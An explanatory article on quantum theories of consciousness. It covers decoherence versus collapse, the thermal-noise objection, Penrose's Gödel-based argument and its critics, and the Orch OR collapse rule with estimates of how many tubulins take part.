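# Quantum theories of consciousness and the thermal-noise objection

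## What is the idea that consciousness depends on quantum physics, and what is the thermal-noise objection?

According to quantum theories of consciousness, conscious experience depends on quantum effects in the brain. The best known theory comes from the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, who propose that these effects occur in microtubules, the protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal scaffolding. The physicist Henry Stapp instead ties experience to quantum measurement, and another physicist, Matthew Fisher, proposes a role for the nuclei of phosphorus atoms. Most brain researchers model the brain as a network of cells that obeys classical physics. Many physicists agree with them because the brain is warm, wet and full of jostling molecules, which should destroy a delicate quantum state long before it could affect thought.

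In this debate, conscious experience means what it is like to see, feel or think something, such as the redness of red or the painfulness of pain. A driver who sees a red light can also report it, remember it and brake for it, and a scientist can ask how the brain produces these abilities without asking what seeing red is like. Philosophers distinguish these abilities from experience, as Ma and Wang (2026) explain in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, and they call the question of why any physical process should come with experience the "hard problem".

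### One molecule in two positions

The quantum vocabulary is easiest to learn on a small example. Tomaz, Mattos and Barbatti (2025), in *The Quantum Measurement Problem*, use the ammonia molecule, a flat triangle of three hydrogen atoms with a nitrogen atom either above it or below it. Call the two arrangements "up" and "down". Quantum mechanics allows a further kind of state, a superposition, which combines both:

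$$|\psi\rangle = a\,|\text{up}\rangle + b\,|\text{down}\rangle, \qquad |a|^2 + |b|^2 = 1$$

The brackets are labels for states, and $a$ and $b$ are complex numbers that set how much of each alternative the state contains. When left alone, the state changes smoothly and predictably according to the Schrödinger equation. But measuring the nitrogen's position always gives one answer, up with probability $|a|^2$ or down with probability $|b|^2$, and measuring it again immediately gives the same answer. In the textbook account, the state has jumped from the superposition to the alternative found, and physicists call this jump collapse. The textbook account does not define what counts as a measurement, and physicists have argued about this for a century.

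A superposition differs from simple ignorance about which way the molecule points, and a table of four numbers, the density matrix, shows how:

$$\rho = \begin{pmatrix} |a|^2 & ab^* \\ ba^* & |b|^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries are the probabilities of up and down. The other two entries (the star marks a complex conjugate) are the coherences, which record the definite phase relation between up and down. If $a = b = 1/\sqrt{2}$, all four entries equal one half. If somebody instead sets the molecule to up or down by tossing a coin, without revealing the result, the diagonal entries are also one half, but the off-diagonal entries are zero. Measuring the position cannot distinguish the two cases, because the result is "up" half the time in both. An experimenter can distinguish them by testing whether the molecule is in the combination $(|\text{up}\rangle + |\text{down}\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$.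 The probability of a "yes" is half the sum of the four entries, which is 1 for the superposition and 1/2 for the coin-tossed molecule. This difference is interference, and it disappears when the coherences are zero.

This matters for the brain because some of the evidence is energy spreading along a microtubule. A calculation may give a non-zero chance of finding the energy at either of two sites, but Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* that this is also true of an ordinary mixture. Only a surviving off-diagonal term shows that the energy is in a superposition of both sites.

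Entanglement appears as soon as the molecule meets something else. Let a gas particle fly past, and let it bounce off one way if the nitrogen is up ($e_1$) and another way if it is down ($e_2$). The pair ends in the state

$$a\,|\text{up}\rangle|e_1\rangle + b\,|\text{down}\rangle|e_2\rangle$$

The two together have a definite quantum state, but neither has one of its own.

### Decoherence, and why it is not collapse

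The same collision explains decoherence. Afterwards, the gas particle's state depends on where the nitrogen was. Describing the molecule alone means averaging over the gas particle, which multiplies each coherence by the overlap $\langle e_2|e_1\rangle$ or its complex conjugate. The overlap is 1 if the particle flies off identically in both cases and 0 if the two outcomes are perfectly distinguishable. One collision may reduce the overlap only slightly, but the effect accumulates over many collisions, and in many models the overlap then shrinks exponentially, as $e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the decoherence time.

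Decoherence is information leaking into the surroundings. Schlosshauer (2019), in *Quantum Decoherence*, illustrates it with the double-slit experiment, in which particles that pass through two slits build up a striped interference pattern on a screen. The stripes disappear if stray particles scatter off the ones passing through and carry away a record of which slit each one took. This happens even if nobody reads the record, and a partial record makes the stripes fainter. The coherence still exists, but it is now shared between the particle and its surroundings. Recovering it would take a measurement on all of them at once, which is practically impossible when the surroundings are a glass of water.

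Decoherence and collapse do different things to the density matrix. For the evenly balanced molecule:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} \xrightarrow{\text{decoherence}} \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} \xrightarrow{\text{collapse}} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \text{ or } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

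Decoherence removes the interference but leaves both alternatives in place, and collapse picks one. The middle matrix has the same numbers as the matrix for the coin-tossed molecule, which is already up or down without our knowing which. Schlosshauer argues that the two cases still differ, because the middle matrix arose from entanglement and its molecule has no definite state of its own. Decoherence does not explain why a single outcome then appears, as *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) also concludes. Some physicists answer that there is no single outcome, and that every outcome occurs in its own branch of the world. Others hold that collapse is a real physical event for which the present equations lack a term.

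Penrose belongs to the second camp, so the distinction matters here. In his theory, gravity makes a superposition collapse by itself after a certain time, and this collapse is what matters for the mind. The superposition must therefore last until gravity collapses it. If the surroundings disrupt it first, the collapse doesn't happen in the way the theory requires.

### Three different claims

The statement that the brain "uses quantum physics" can mean three things, and arguments in this field often shift from one meaning to another.

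The weakest version, the chemistry claim, is that the brain's molecules obey quantum mechanics. This is true of all molecules, because quantum mechanics explains why atoms are stable and how they bond. Adams and Petruccione (2019) call such effects trivial in *Quantum effects in the brain*, and nobody disputes them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* (2004, revised 2024), the controversy is over whether quantum events are relevant to the brain activity that accompanies mental activity.

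The signalling claim is stronger. It holds that coherence, entanglement or tunnelling (the passage of a particle through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb) changes how neurons process signals, so a purely classical model of a neuron would get something wrong. Adams and Petruccione take encouragement from work on photosynthesis and on the magnetic compass of birds, where researchers have proposed that living things use such effects at ordinary temperatures. These proposals are a reason to look for similar effects in the brain, but they don't yet show that synapses use them.

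The experience claim, which is stronger still, is that experience consists in a quantum state or event, or cannot occur without one. Ma and Wang distinguish this "constitutive" role from that of an enabling condition. Even if entangled nuclei did alter when a neuron fires, experience might depend only on the pattern of firing, however it was produced. The signalling claim would then be true and the experience claim false.

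The main families of proposals divide as follows.

- **Microtubule collapse:** Penrose and Hameroff make the experience claim, since in their theory, Orch OR, each gravitational collapse in the microtubules is a moment of experience.
- **Nuclear spins:** Fisher makes, in the first place, the signalling claim, with entangled phosphorus nuclei coordinating the activity of separate neurons.
- **Mind-caused collapse:** Stapp, following the physicist Eugene Wigner, makes the experience claim in reverse, so that conscious acts bring about or steer collapses where Penrose has collapses give rise to consciousness.

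Ma and Wang read Fisher's hypothesis as a proposal about what realises experience, but the mechanism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, runs only from nuclear spins to the release of neurotransmitter. Quantum cognition, another line of research, makes none of the three claims. It uses the mathematics of quantum theory to model human judgments, such as how survey answers change with the order of the questions, and it is compatible with an entirely classical brain.

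### The objection and its two parts

The thermal-noise objection is that heat and molecular collisions in the brain destroy quantum effects before they can influence thought or experience. Of the three claims, it challenges all but the one about chemistry. It includes two arguments, one about energy and one about information.

The energy-scale argument compares the energy involved in a proposed quantum effect with the thermal energy $kT$, the typical energy of random molecular motion. At body temperature, $kT$ is about 0.027 electronvolts. In a system at thermal equilibrium, two states separated by an energy $E$ are occupied in the ratio $e^{-E/kT}$. If the gap is ten times $kT$, the upper state holds about one molecule for every 22,000 in the lower, and heat hardly disturbs the arrangement. If the gap is a tenth of $kT$, the upper state holds about 90 molecules for every 100 in the lower.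 Random collisions then constantly push molecules back and forth between the states, and it is hard to see how the difference between them could carry a signal.

The decoherence argument does not depend on the surroundings supplying energy. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, the calculation most often cited against Penrose and Hameroff, Tegmark (1999) distinguishes processes that transfer energy between a system and its surroundings from those that transfer information. His example is a tiny grain in a jar of water. Friction needs a great many collisions to slow the grain, because each water molecule takes away only a small fraction of its momentum. But if the grain is in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart, the first water molecule to hit it carries away essentially all the information about which place it was in, which effectively destroys the superposition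 at once. A large object can therefore lose its coherence almost immediately even if the heat of its surroundings otherwise has little effect on it.

Strictly speaking, "thermal noise" is a poor name for the half of the objection that concerns decoherence. *Decoherence, Einselection, and the Existential Interpretation (the Rough Guide)* distinguishes noise, in which the environment disturbs the system, from decoherence, in which the system leaves its mark on the environment. Energy differences far below $kT$ also need not mean rapid decoherence. Nuclear spins in a weak magnetic field have such small energy differences, yet they interact so weakly with their surroundings that their coherence can last a long time. A reply to one argument may therefore not answer the other.

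### How long is long enough?

Tegmark judges whether a decoherence time is long or short by comparing it with the system's dynamical timescale, the time over which the system's own behaviour unfolds. A superposition that lasts longer than this can affect what the system does. If it decays far sooner, the system behaves classically, even though its parts obey quantum mechanics.

The relevant times for the brain run from about a millisecond to about a second. Tegmark estimates that a neuron takes 0.1 to 1 millisecond to fire, and that speech, thought and movement take 0.01 to 1 second. Sensory processing can take as little as tens of milliseconds, while decisions and working memory draw on information over hundreds of milliseconds or, in some tasks, minutes, according to *Intrinsic timescales in the visual cortex change with selective attention*.

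Conscious perception seems to be towards the slow end. Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026), in *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, showed people a rapid stream of vertical lines spreading out from a centre. When the lower half of one line was shifted slightly to the side, viewers saw the shift in every line of the stream. When a later line had the opposite shift, the two blended, and viewers could identify the direction no better than chance. Scalp recordings of electrical activity still distinguished streams with two shifts from streams with one, so the brain had registered both. An early pattern, about 200 milliseconds after a shift, tracked the individual shifts, and a later one, at roughly 400 to 600 milliseconds, corresponded to the blended percept. Viewers also had to press a button to report what they saw, so the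 later pattern may partly reflect the report. Even so, the brain kept processing the stream for several hundred milliseconds before the percept was settled.

Tegmark's estimates of decoherence times in the brain are more than ten orders of magnitude shorter than these times. How much that matters depends on the theory. Gassab and colleagues assume that Penrose's idea is plausible only if quantum effects last at least until a neuron has fired, about a millisecond. A theory that requires only a brief quantum event to affect the outcome of a slower classical process, such as the release of neurotransmitter at a synapse, could work with much shorter times.

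## Why did Penrose and others look for the mind in quantum physics?

Penrose came to quantum theories of the mind through mathematical logic. As a new graduate student at Cambridge in the early 1950s, he sat in on a course that covered a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel about the limits of formal proof. Penrose (1996) recalls that until then he probably held something close to "strong AI", the view that thinking is a kind of computation. The theorem convinced him that human understanding goes beyond anything a computer can do. If he is right and the brain is a physical object, some process in the brain must be impossible to simulate on a computer.

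Two other motives drew people to quantum physics. One is the unsolved problem of measurement. It convinces Penrose that physics needs a new theory, whatever the truth about minds, and it has led others to propose that consciousness causes collapse. The other is the unity of experience. Separate groups of neurons process the colour, sound and meaning of a scene, yet a person experiences the scene as one. Entangled particles seem to offer a parallel because they share a single joint state. Both motives make quantum physics look like a promising place to search, but only the argument from Gödel's theorem is meant to show that a brain running on computable physics could not do what human minds do.

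### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a list of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them, all stated so explicitly that a computer could check every step. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe adding and multiplying whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true.

For any such system $F$ that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence $G(F)$ that amounts to "$F$ does not prove this sentence". Feferman (1995) explains in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* that if $F$ is consistent, it does not prove $G(F)$. Since this is what $G(F)$ asserts, $G(F)$ is then true. A consistent $F$ also cannot prove its own consistency.

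Penrose prefers a version about computer programs, which gives the same result in a few lines. Number all possible programs, and write $C_q(n)$ for the run of program $q$ on the input $n$. Some runs stop and others go on for ever. Let $A$ be a program that tries to certify the endless ones: given the pair $(q,n)$, it stops only if $C_q(n)$ never stops. Now give $A$ the same number twice. What it does then depends on one number, so this way of using $A$ is itself one of the numbered programs, say number $k$:

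$$A(n,n) = C_k(n), \qquad \text{and so, for } n = k, \qquad A(k,k) = C_k(k)$$

If this run stopped, $A$ would have certified that $C_k(k)$ never stops, but $C_k(k)$ is this same run. The run therefore never stops. A human reader who trusts $A$ can see this, although $A$ can never certify it.

### From the theorem to the mind

Penrose's basic argument, which the philosopher John Lucas had put forward in a similar form in 1961, runs as follows.

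1. Suppose that some formal system $F$ proves exactly what human mathematicians can in principle establish.
2. Mathematicians trust their own methods, so they can see that $F$ is sound.
3. A sound system is consistent, so $G(F)$ is true and $F$ does not prove it.
4. Mathematicians can follow this reasoning, so they can establish $G(F)$.
5. They can therefore establish something that $F$ cannot prove, which contradicts the supposition.
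6. The same holds for every $F$. No formal system, and so no computer program, reproduces human mathematical understanding.

The trouble is in the second step. Gödel's theorem shows only that if $F$ is consistent, then $G(F)$ is true. Responding to an earlier argument of this kind, the philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that the machine can prove this conditional too. The human has an advantage only if they can also tell that $F$ is consistent. That may be easy for a short list of familiar axioms. But Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that a system that captured our reasoning might be as complicated as the brain, and we have no reason to think we could inspect it and see that it never contradicts itself.

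Penrose tried to close this gap by treating $F$ as a set of axioms and rules, each simple enough for a mathematician to check. Chalmers replies that a brain simulation would not have this form. Logicians can convert any program that outputs theorems into axioms and rules, but the resulting "rules" may be as opaque as the original program.

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself claimed only that either the human mind surpasses every machine or some mathematical truths are beyond any human proof. He believed the first but did not think he had proved it. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, tests whether the theorem supports a stronger conclusion. He works in a formal theory called EAT, which adds to Peano arithmetic some principles about truth and about $K$. $K$ stands for everything an idealised human mind can prove, and $K$ written before a statement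 means that this mind can prove it. $F_e$ is the formal system generated by program number $e$.

| Claim | In symbols | Compatible with EAT? |
|---|---|---|
| Some program matches the idealised mind | $\exists e\,(K = F_e)$ | Yes |
| The mind knows that some program matches it | $K\,\exists e\,(K = F_e)$ | Yes |
| There is a particular program that the mind knows to be its match | $\exists e\,K(K = F_e)$ | No |

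The difference is like that between knowing that someone in a crowd is the oldest and knowing who it is. Under these principles, we could be machines, and could even know it, without being able to know which machine we are. Penrose's basic argument rules out only the claim in the bottom row, so it supports his conclusion that mathematicians don't use a "knowably sound" algorithm, but it doesn't show that they use no algorithm.

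Penrose cannot simply assume that the idealised mind can always tell whether a system is consistent. Koellner's example was Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as an extra axiom. This system is consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true, which nobody knew in 2018. A proof found with AI has since settled that case, but no computer can settle every such case, so assuming that the mind can do so assumes the conclusion.

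### The second version

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) Penrose offered a new argument that does not require anyone to inspect $F$. Chalmers thought it much better than the earlier one and complained that most reviewers had missed it. In Penrose's later restatement, "I am $F$" is shorthand for "$F$ captures every method of proof open to humans".

1. Suppose that I am $F$. Then $F$ is sound, because it contains only genuine methods of proof.
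2. Let $F'$ be $F$ with the extra axiom "I am $F$". On the same supposition this axiom is true, so $F'$ is sound as well.
3. By Gödel's theorem, $G(F')$ is then true, and $F'$ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that if I am $F$, then $G(F')$ is true. Drawing conclusions from "I am $F$" is precisely what $F'$ is for, so $F'$ ought to be able to prove $G(F')$.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not $F$, whatever $F$ may be.

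Here the complexity of $F$ no longer matters. The argument needs only that I trust my own reasoning, and Chalmers attacks that premise, with a proof suggested to him by Daryl McCullough. Let $B(X)$ mean that a reasoner believes $X$. Assume that the reasoner knows its own beliefs, draws simple logical conclusions from them, and is certain that it never believes a contradiction. Gödel's method yields a sentence $S$ that amounts to "I do not believe $S$":

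$$S \leftrightarrow \neg B(S)$$

If the reasoner believed $S$, it would believe both that it does not believe $S$ and that it does, which is a contradiction. The reasoner can see this, and it is certain that it never believes contradictions, so it concludes that it does not believe $S$. But that conclusion is $S$ itself, so the reasoner now believes $S$ and therefore believes a contradiction.

This proof never assumes that the reasoner is a computer, so any reasoner that is certain of its own consistency in this way runs into a contradiction, even one with a non-computable brain. Chalmers therefore blames the contradiction in Penrose's argument on this certainty rather than on the supposition "I am $F$". He says we may be sound, but we cannot know it with complete certainty. *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (Sarma, 2006) quotes a review in which McCullough similarly concludes that the limit lies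 in our ability to reason about our own reasoning, and gives humans no advantage over computers.

Penrose answers that a reasoner can safely trust itself if it limits the kind of sentence it judges. In his argument, these sentences all have the form "this computation never stops". He imagines a reasoner that asserts such a sentence exactly when it is true. This reasoner can safely consider its own reliability, because "I do not believe this sentence" does not have that form and the reasoner never has to judge it.

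The restriction blocks Chalmers's paradox, but it is doubtful whether Penrose's own argument survives it. The argument has to use the supposition "I am $F$", which is a statement about everything humans can prove. According to Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, the argument seems to need unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which make its premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions either break a step or require further assumptions. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, reconstructed the argument in a system called DTK, in which statements about truth can themselves be true or false. There the argument is invalid, and neither half of Gödel's either-or can be proved or refuted.

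The dispute is not entirely over. In *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, Corradini and Galvan (2022) argue that the two steps Koellner rejects are legitimate on a suitable reading. Penrose wanted a result about arithmetic, but they find that even on this reading the argument shows only that a formal system that captured all the arithmetic humans can know would still be unable to derive some truth outside arithmetic that humans know.

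### Mistakes and idealised mathematicians

Both versions concern what mathematicians could do in principle, but actual mathematicians make mistakes. McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, cites Alfred Kempe, whose 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted for eleven years before its flaw came to light in 1890. McDermott adds that a computer program need not be sound, as a logical system should be. A program can follow its instructions perfectly and still print false statements, or contradict itself on one subject while being reliable on another. If McDermott were given a listing of the program that runs his brain, he would have no reason to believe that its conclusions were always correct, and both of Penrose's arguments depend on that belief.

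Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that he is interested in the standard they use to do so. If mathematicians were mere computers, he asks, how could they strive towards an ideal that lies beyond computation? He is assuming that the ideal lies beyond computation, which is what his argument was supposed to establish. Correcting errors is also not obviously beyond a computer, since a program can recheck its work and withdraw a result.

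Penrose's other reply is that an algorithm too complicated for us to recognise as sound is logically possible but far-fetched. Natural selection could hardly have equipped our ancestors with an algorithm for advanced set theory, because nothing in their lives depended on it. He thinks that evolution favoured a general capacity to understand, which mathematicians later put to new use. That is a reasonable account of how mathematics became possible, but it works equally well if the general capacity is computational. Engineers who built a mathematical robot would not have to know that it was sound, either. Penrose argues that they would at least understand the procedures that produced it, and could derive a formal system from those. McDermott answers that they would also have to show that the procedures never lead to a mistake, whatever random events occur.

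One can reject Penrose's argument without believing that the mind is a computer. Feferman considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, noting that mathematicians find proofs by insight and trial and error, not by working through all possible derivations. He found several technical errors in Penrose's logic, most of which Penrose later accepted, but judged that they would not by themselves defeat the argument. He objected instead that Gödel's theorem does nothing to strengthen the case against the computational model, a view he already shared with Penrose.

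Recent AI mathematics bears on a different part of Penrose's case. In 1996 he expected that a computer without genuine understanding would usually give itself away under sensitive enough questioning, and he did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could manage the fluent conversation about logic that he had written for one in his book. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check each step, and independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Alpöge steered the search but credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann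 hypothesis passes independent checks*). This counts heavily against the expectation that mathematical insight is beyond machines. A defender of Penrose can still reply that the machine found a truth without understanding it, since an attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The result doesn't affect Penrose's logical argument, which claims that no single sound formal system yields everything humans can come to see. A Lean proof is itself a proof in a formal system, so however many hard theorems machines prove this way, logicians' existing assessments of that claim are unaffected.

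### From non-computable thought to new physics

If Penrose is right that human understanding is not computable, he needs to explain it with a physical process that no computer can simulate, even with unlimited time and memory. Classical physics as we use it doesn't seem to offer one, since a computer can calculate the motion of colliding molecules as accurately as anyone likes.

Ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't avoid Penrose's argument either. A quantum computer holds many two-state systems, called qubits, in a joint superposition, which lets it solve certain problems in far fewer steps. But a Turing machine, the idealised computer that defines what is computable, can do the same work by storing the numbers that describe the superposition and updating them step by step. For 50 qubits there are $2^{50}$ of these numbers, about a million billion, and each further qubit doubles the list. The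 simulation soon becomes impractically slow, but it remains possible in principle, which is all that matters for Gödel's theorem. Random measurement results make no difference, because the machine can calculate the probability of every result and report the most likely answer. A quantum computer can therefore compute only what a Turing machine can. Penrose's argument would apply to the brain even if the brain were a quantum computer with perfect coherence and no thermal noise.

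This is why Penrose looks to collapse, the one place where he thinks present theory is incomplete. He proposes that gravity causes collapse, a process he calls objective reduction, and that no computer could predict which state results, as distinct from when the collapse happens. The outcome of a collapse across many microtubules at once could then alter the strengths of synapses over thousands of neurons.

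Penrose proposes that the choice of outcome in collapse is non-computable because the Gödel argument calls for it, though nothing in the physics of collapse requires it. He calls his reasons for expecting non-computability far from conclusive. He also acknowledges that a very similar theory of gravity-induced collapse, which grew out of work by the physicist Lajos Diósi, makes the outcome purely random. Someone could accept that gravity causes collapse and see no connection with mathematics.

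The argument also leads to a stronger conclusion than Penrose might want. Imagine a Turing machine with an "oracle", an extra command that always reports correctly whether a given program will stop. This machine can do things no computer can, yet the construction with $C_k(k)$ works for it too. The missing theory must therefore go beyond oracle machines, beyond machines with an oracle for oracle machines, and so on through a very long series. Penrose accepts this and concludes that understanding is something very mysterious. Chalmers's paradox suggests a less exotic explanation. If the same reasoning rules out every mechanism anyone can specify, computable or not, the reasoning may be wrong.

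Experiments could not detect non-computability directly, because some program can reproduce any finite list of results. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made the related objection that a person produces only a finite amount of speech and writing in a lifetime, so some program could produce the same. Penrose answers that the same reasoning would prevent us from inferring any law of nature from observations, and that a program with a stored answer for every possible question would have to be exponentially larger than the person it imitated. He compares the problem of testing whether collapse is non-computable with that of testing determinism. Nobody can observe that the planets move deterministically, but physicists test Newton's theory in other ways and then accept what it implies. Physicists could accept a non-computable theory of collapse in the same way, but nobody had written one down when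 he made the comparison.

Another gap is that Penrose's arguments are about recognising that certain mathematical statements are true, while his theory is about conscious experience in general. McDermott objects that Penrose treats insight, awareness and free will as a single attribute, so that a computer lacking one must lack them all. He asks what this would mean for five-year-old children, who don't follow Gödelian reasoning but certainly feel pain.

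McDermott concludes that the physical half of *Shadows of the Mind* has little plausibility without the logical half. Penrose disagrees, because he believes that physics needs a theory of collapse for reasons unrelated to the mind. That is a fair defence of gravitational collapse, which physicists can test on objects unrelated to brains. But it gives no reason to expect that collapse does anything in a neuron, so the case for that has to come from biology.

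## How is consciousness supposed to arise in microtubules?

Penrose proposed in 1989 that quantum computations in the brain end in a physical collapse, but he knew of no part of the brain that could perform them. Hameroff, who had spent the 1980s modelling microtubules as information processors, suggested that microtubules could. The two began working together in the early 1990s and called their theory orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. They have changed it a good deal since, and some objections apply only to certain versions.

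A microtubule's wall is a lattice of tubulin dimers, each about 8 nanometres long, arranged in 13 parallel columns so that every dimer touches six neighbours. In Hameroff's early models, a dimer switches between two states depending on the states of its neighbours, so patterns travel along the tube. Hameroff and Penrose's 1996 statement of the theory, *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules*, puts the patterns' speed at 8 to 800 metres a second. *Consciousness in the universe* (Hameroff and Penrose, 2014) estimates that a neuron with a billion tubulins, each switching ten million times a second, could perform $10^{16}$ operations a second, as many as conventional estimates give for the whole brain. But Penrose thinks ordinary computation like this is not enough for consciousness, so the theory adds quantum superposition and collapse.

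### From a synapse to a moment of experience

In the 2014 version a conscious moment comes about as follows.

1. Each tubulin takes one of two states. The protein has oily pockets that keep water out, and ring-shaped groups of atoms in them hold electrons that can shift from side to side. The electrons' charge, or perhaps their magnetism, points one way or the other along a spiral path through the microtubule, like a 0 or a 1.
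2. Synapses set the starting pattern. An incoming signal lets calcium into a dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, and the calcium activates an enzyme called CaMKII. The enzyme has six legs whose spacing matches the tubulin lattice, so it could in principle mark six tubulins at once.
3. Tubulins enter a superposition of both states. Electrons that shift by about a nanometre pull nearby atomic nuclei along by a few femtometres (millionths of a nanometre), roughly the width of a nucleus. The superposition therefore contains two slightly different arrangements of mass.
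4. Entanglement extends the superposition to more tubulins, in the same neuron and in others, and the joint state evolves as a quantum computation. The person is not yet aware of anything.
5. The superposition stays isolated from its surroundings until it contains enough displaced mass to collapse by itself.
6. It collapses, leaving every tubulin in a definite state. Penrose holds that no computer could predict which.
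7. The collapse is a moment of conscious experience.
8. The new pattern of tubulin states influences whether the neuron fires and, later, how strong its synapses are.

A well-known drawing can be seen as either a vase or two faces. According to Hameroff and Penrose, microtubules in the visual and frontal areas of the brain hold both readings in superposition before the viewer is aware of either. The superposition then collapses to one reading, which the viewer sees.

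If gravity makes superpositions collapse, it does so everywhere, not only in brains. Hameroff and Penrose accept this and suppose that every collapse comes with a "proto-conscious" event without content. In their theory, collapses in brains differ because they are organised, or "orchestrated". Sergi, Messina and colleagues (2025), in *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, compare unorganised collapses to musicians tuning up separately. Synaptic activity, calcium and the proteins that attach to microtubules are supposed to organise the collapses by adjusting the superposition without collapsing it. Although they are sympathetic to the theory, Sergi and colleagues found no theoretical study of how these slow processes would steer the quantum state.

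Hameroff and Penrose also recognised in 1996 that an attached protein would decohere the superposition if it responded to a tubulin's state. They therefore assumed that tubulins at the attachment points take no part in the superposition, and that these points limit which patterns can form, as the fixed points of a vibrating string do. To shield the superposition from the rest of the cell, they proposed a sheath of ordered water up to 3 nanometres thick, the tube's hollow core, and a surrounding gel that forms and dissolves in cycles. By 2014 they were relying mainly on the oily pockets. They called the gel a moot point, because they thought experiments had shown coherence in warm microtubules without it.

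The last step, the effect on the neuron, is the least developed. Hameroff and Penrose cite recordings from awake animals in which the voltage that triggers a neuron varies from one firing to the next more than the standard model of the neuron predicts. They suggest that microtubules cause the variation. The recordings show that the standard model leaves something out, but an ordinary electrical or chemical process could equally well explain the variation. The proposed effect on synapses is easier to picture, since motor proteins carry supplies along microtubules and a new pattern of tubulin states might redirect the motors. But these motors move about a micrometre a second, so a delivery along a 100-micrometre dendrite takes more than a minute, which is fast enough for learning but far too slow for a decision.

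### The collapse rule and the number of tubulins

General relativity describes gravity as the curving of space and time by mass, so a mass in two places at once would curve spacetime in two ways at once. The Schrödinger equation needs a single time in which the state can change, and Penrose argues that two different spacetimes do not share one exactly. He treats the mismatch as an uncertainty in energy, $E_G$. An unstable atomic nucleus also has an uncertain energy, and the larger the uncertainty, the sooner it decays. Penrose applies the same relation to superpositions:

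$$t \approx \frac{\hbar}{E_G}$$

Here $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$, about $1.05\times10^{-34}$ joule-seconds. $E_G$ is the gravitational self-energy of the distribution that remains when one of the two mass distributions is subtracted from the other. If the two alternatives are the same rigid object in two positions, $E_G$ is the energy needed to pull two copies of it from complete overlap to that distance apart, against their gravitational attraction alone. The time $t$ is an average, like the average lifetime of a radioactive atom. The collapse affects the whole entangled state at once.

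Under this rule, small objects can stay in superposition much longer than large ones. Mureika calculates in *Implications for cognitive quantum computation and decoherence limits* that a single proton or neutron, superposed over its own width, would take about $10^{15}$ seconds, or tens of millions of years, to collapse. A milligram grain in two places a hundredth of a millimetre apart would collapse in less than $10^{-16}$ seconds.

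For tubulin, Hameroff and Penrose start from the carbon nucleus. It has a mass $m$ of $2.0\times10^{-26}$ kilograms, they take its radius $a$ as $2.5\times10^{-15}$ metres, and they suppose that it shifts by at least that distance:

$$E_C \approx \frac{Gm^2}{a} \approx 1.1\times10^{-47}\ \text{joules}$$

A tubulin dimer weighs as much as about 9,200 carbon atoms, so it contributes an energy $E_1$ of about $10^{-43}$ joules. If $N$ tubulins together must supply $E_G$, then

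$$N\,t \approx \frac{\hbar}{E_1}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $N$ or $t$, so halving the collapse time doubles the number of tubulins required. With the constants above, the right-hand side is about $10^9$ tubulin-seconds. The 1996 calculation rounded more heavily and got about half that, and the published tubulin counts for the slower collapses follow that lower value.

| Collapse time | Published number of tubulins | Number that keeps the product at $5\times10^8$ |
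|---|---|---|
| 500 milliseconds | $10^9$ | $10^9$ |
| 50 milliseconds | $10^{10}$ | $10^{10}$ |
| 25 milliseconds | $2\times10^{10}$ | $2\times10^{10}$ |
| $10^{-7}$ seconds | $10^{15}$ | $5\times10^{15}$ |
| $10^{-8}$ seconds | $10^{18}$ | $5\times10^{16}$ |

The 500-millisecond entry comes from experiments by the physiologist Benjamin Libet, which suggested that the brain needs about that long to make a stimulus conscious. The 25-millisecond entry matches gamma waves, the rhythm of about 40 cycles a second that Hameroff and Penrose consider the best electrical sign of consciousness. The last two entries belong to the later, faster version of the theory. The count for $10^{-7}$ seconds, which Ma and Wang report, is a fifth of what the rule requires. The count for $10^{-8}$ seconds includes every tubulin in a billion neurons and is twenty times what the rule requires.

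The number of neurons involved in a collapse depends partly on how many tubulins each neuron contains. Hameroff and Penrose put this at ten million in 1996, citing a measurement, and at a billion in 2014. If one tubulin in a thousand takes part, a collapse in 25 milliseconds involves 20,000 neurons with the larger figure, about the size usually proposed for a group of neurons that work together, and two million with the smaller one. A collapse in $10^{-7}$ seconds involves five billion neurons with the larger figure, about a twentieth of the brain, and more neurons than the brain has with the smaller one. The physicist Danko Georgiev objected that there are not enough tubulins, and Hameroff and Penrose replied that the number taking part is uncertain and could be much larger.

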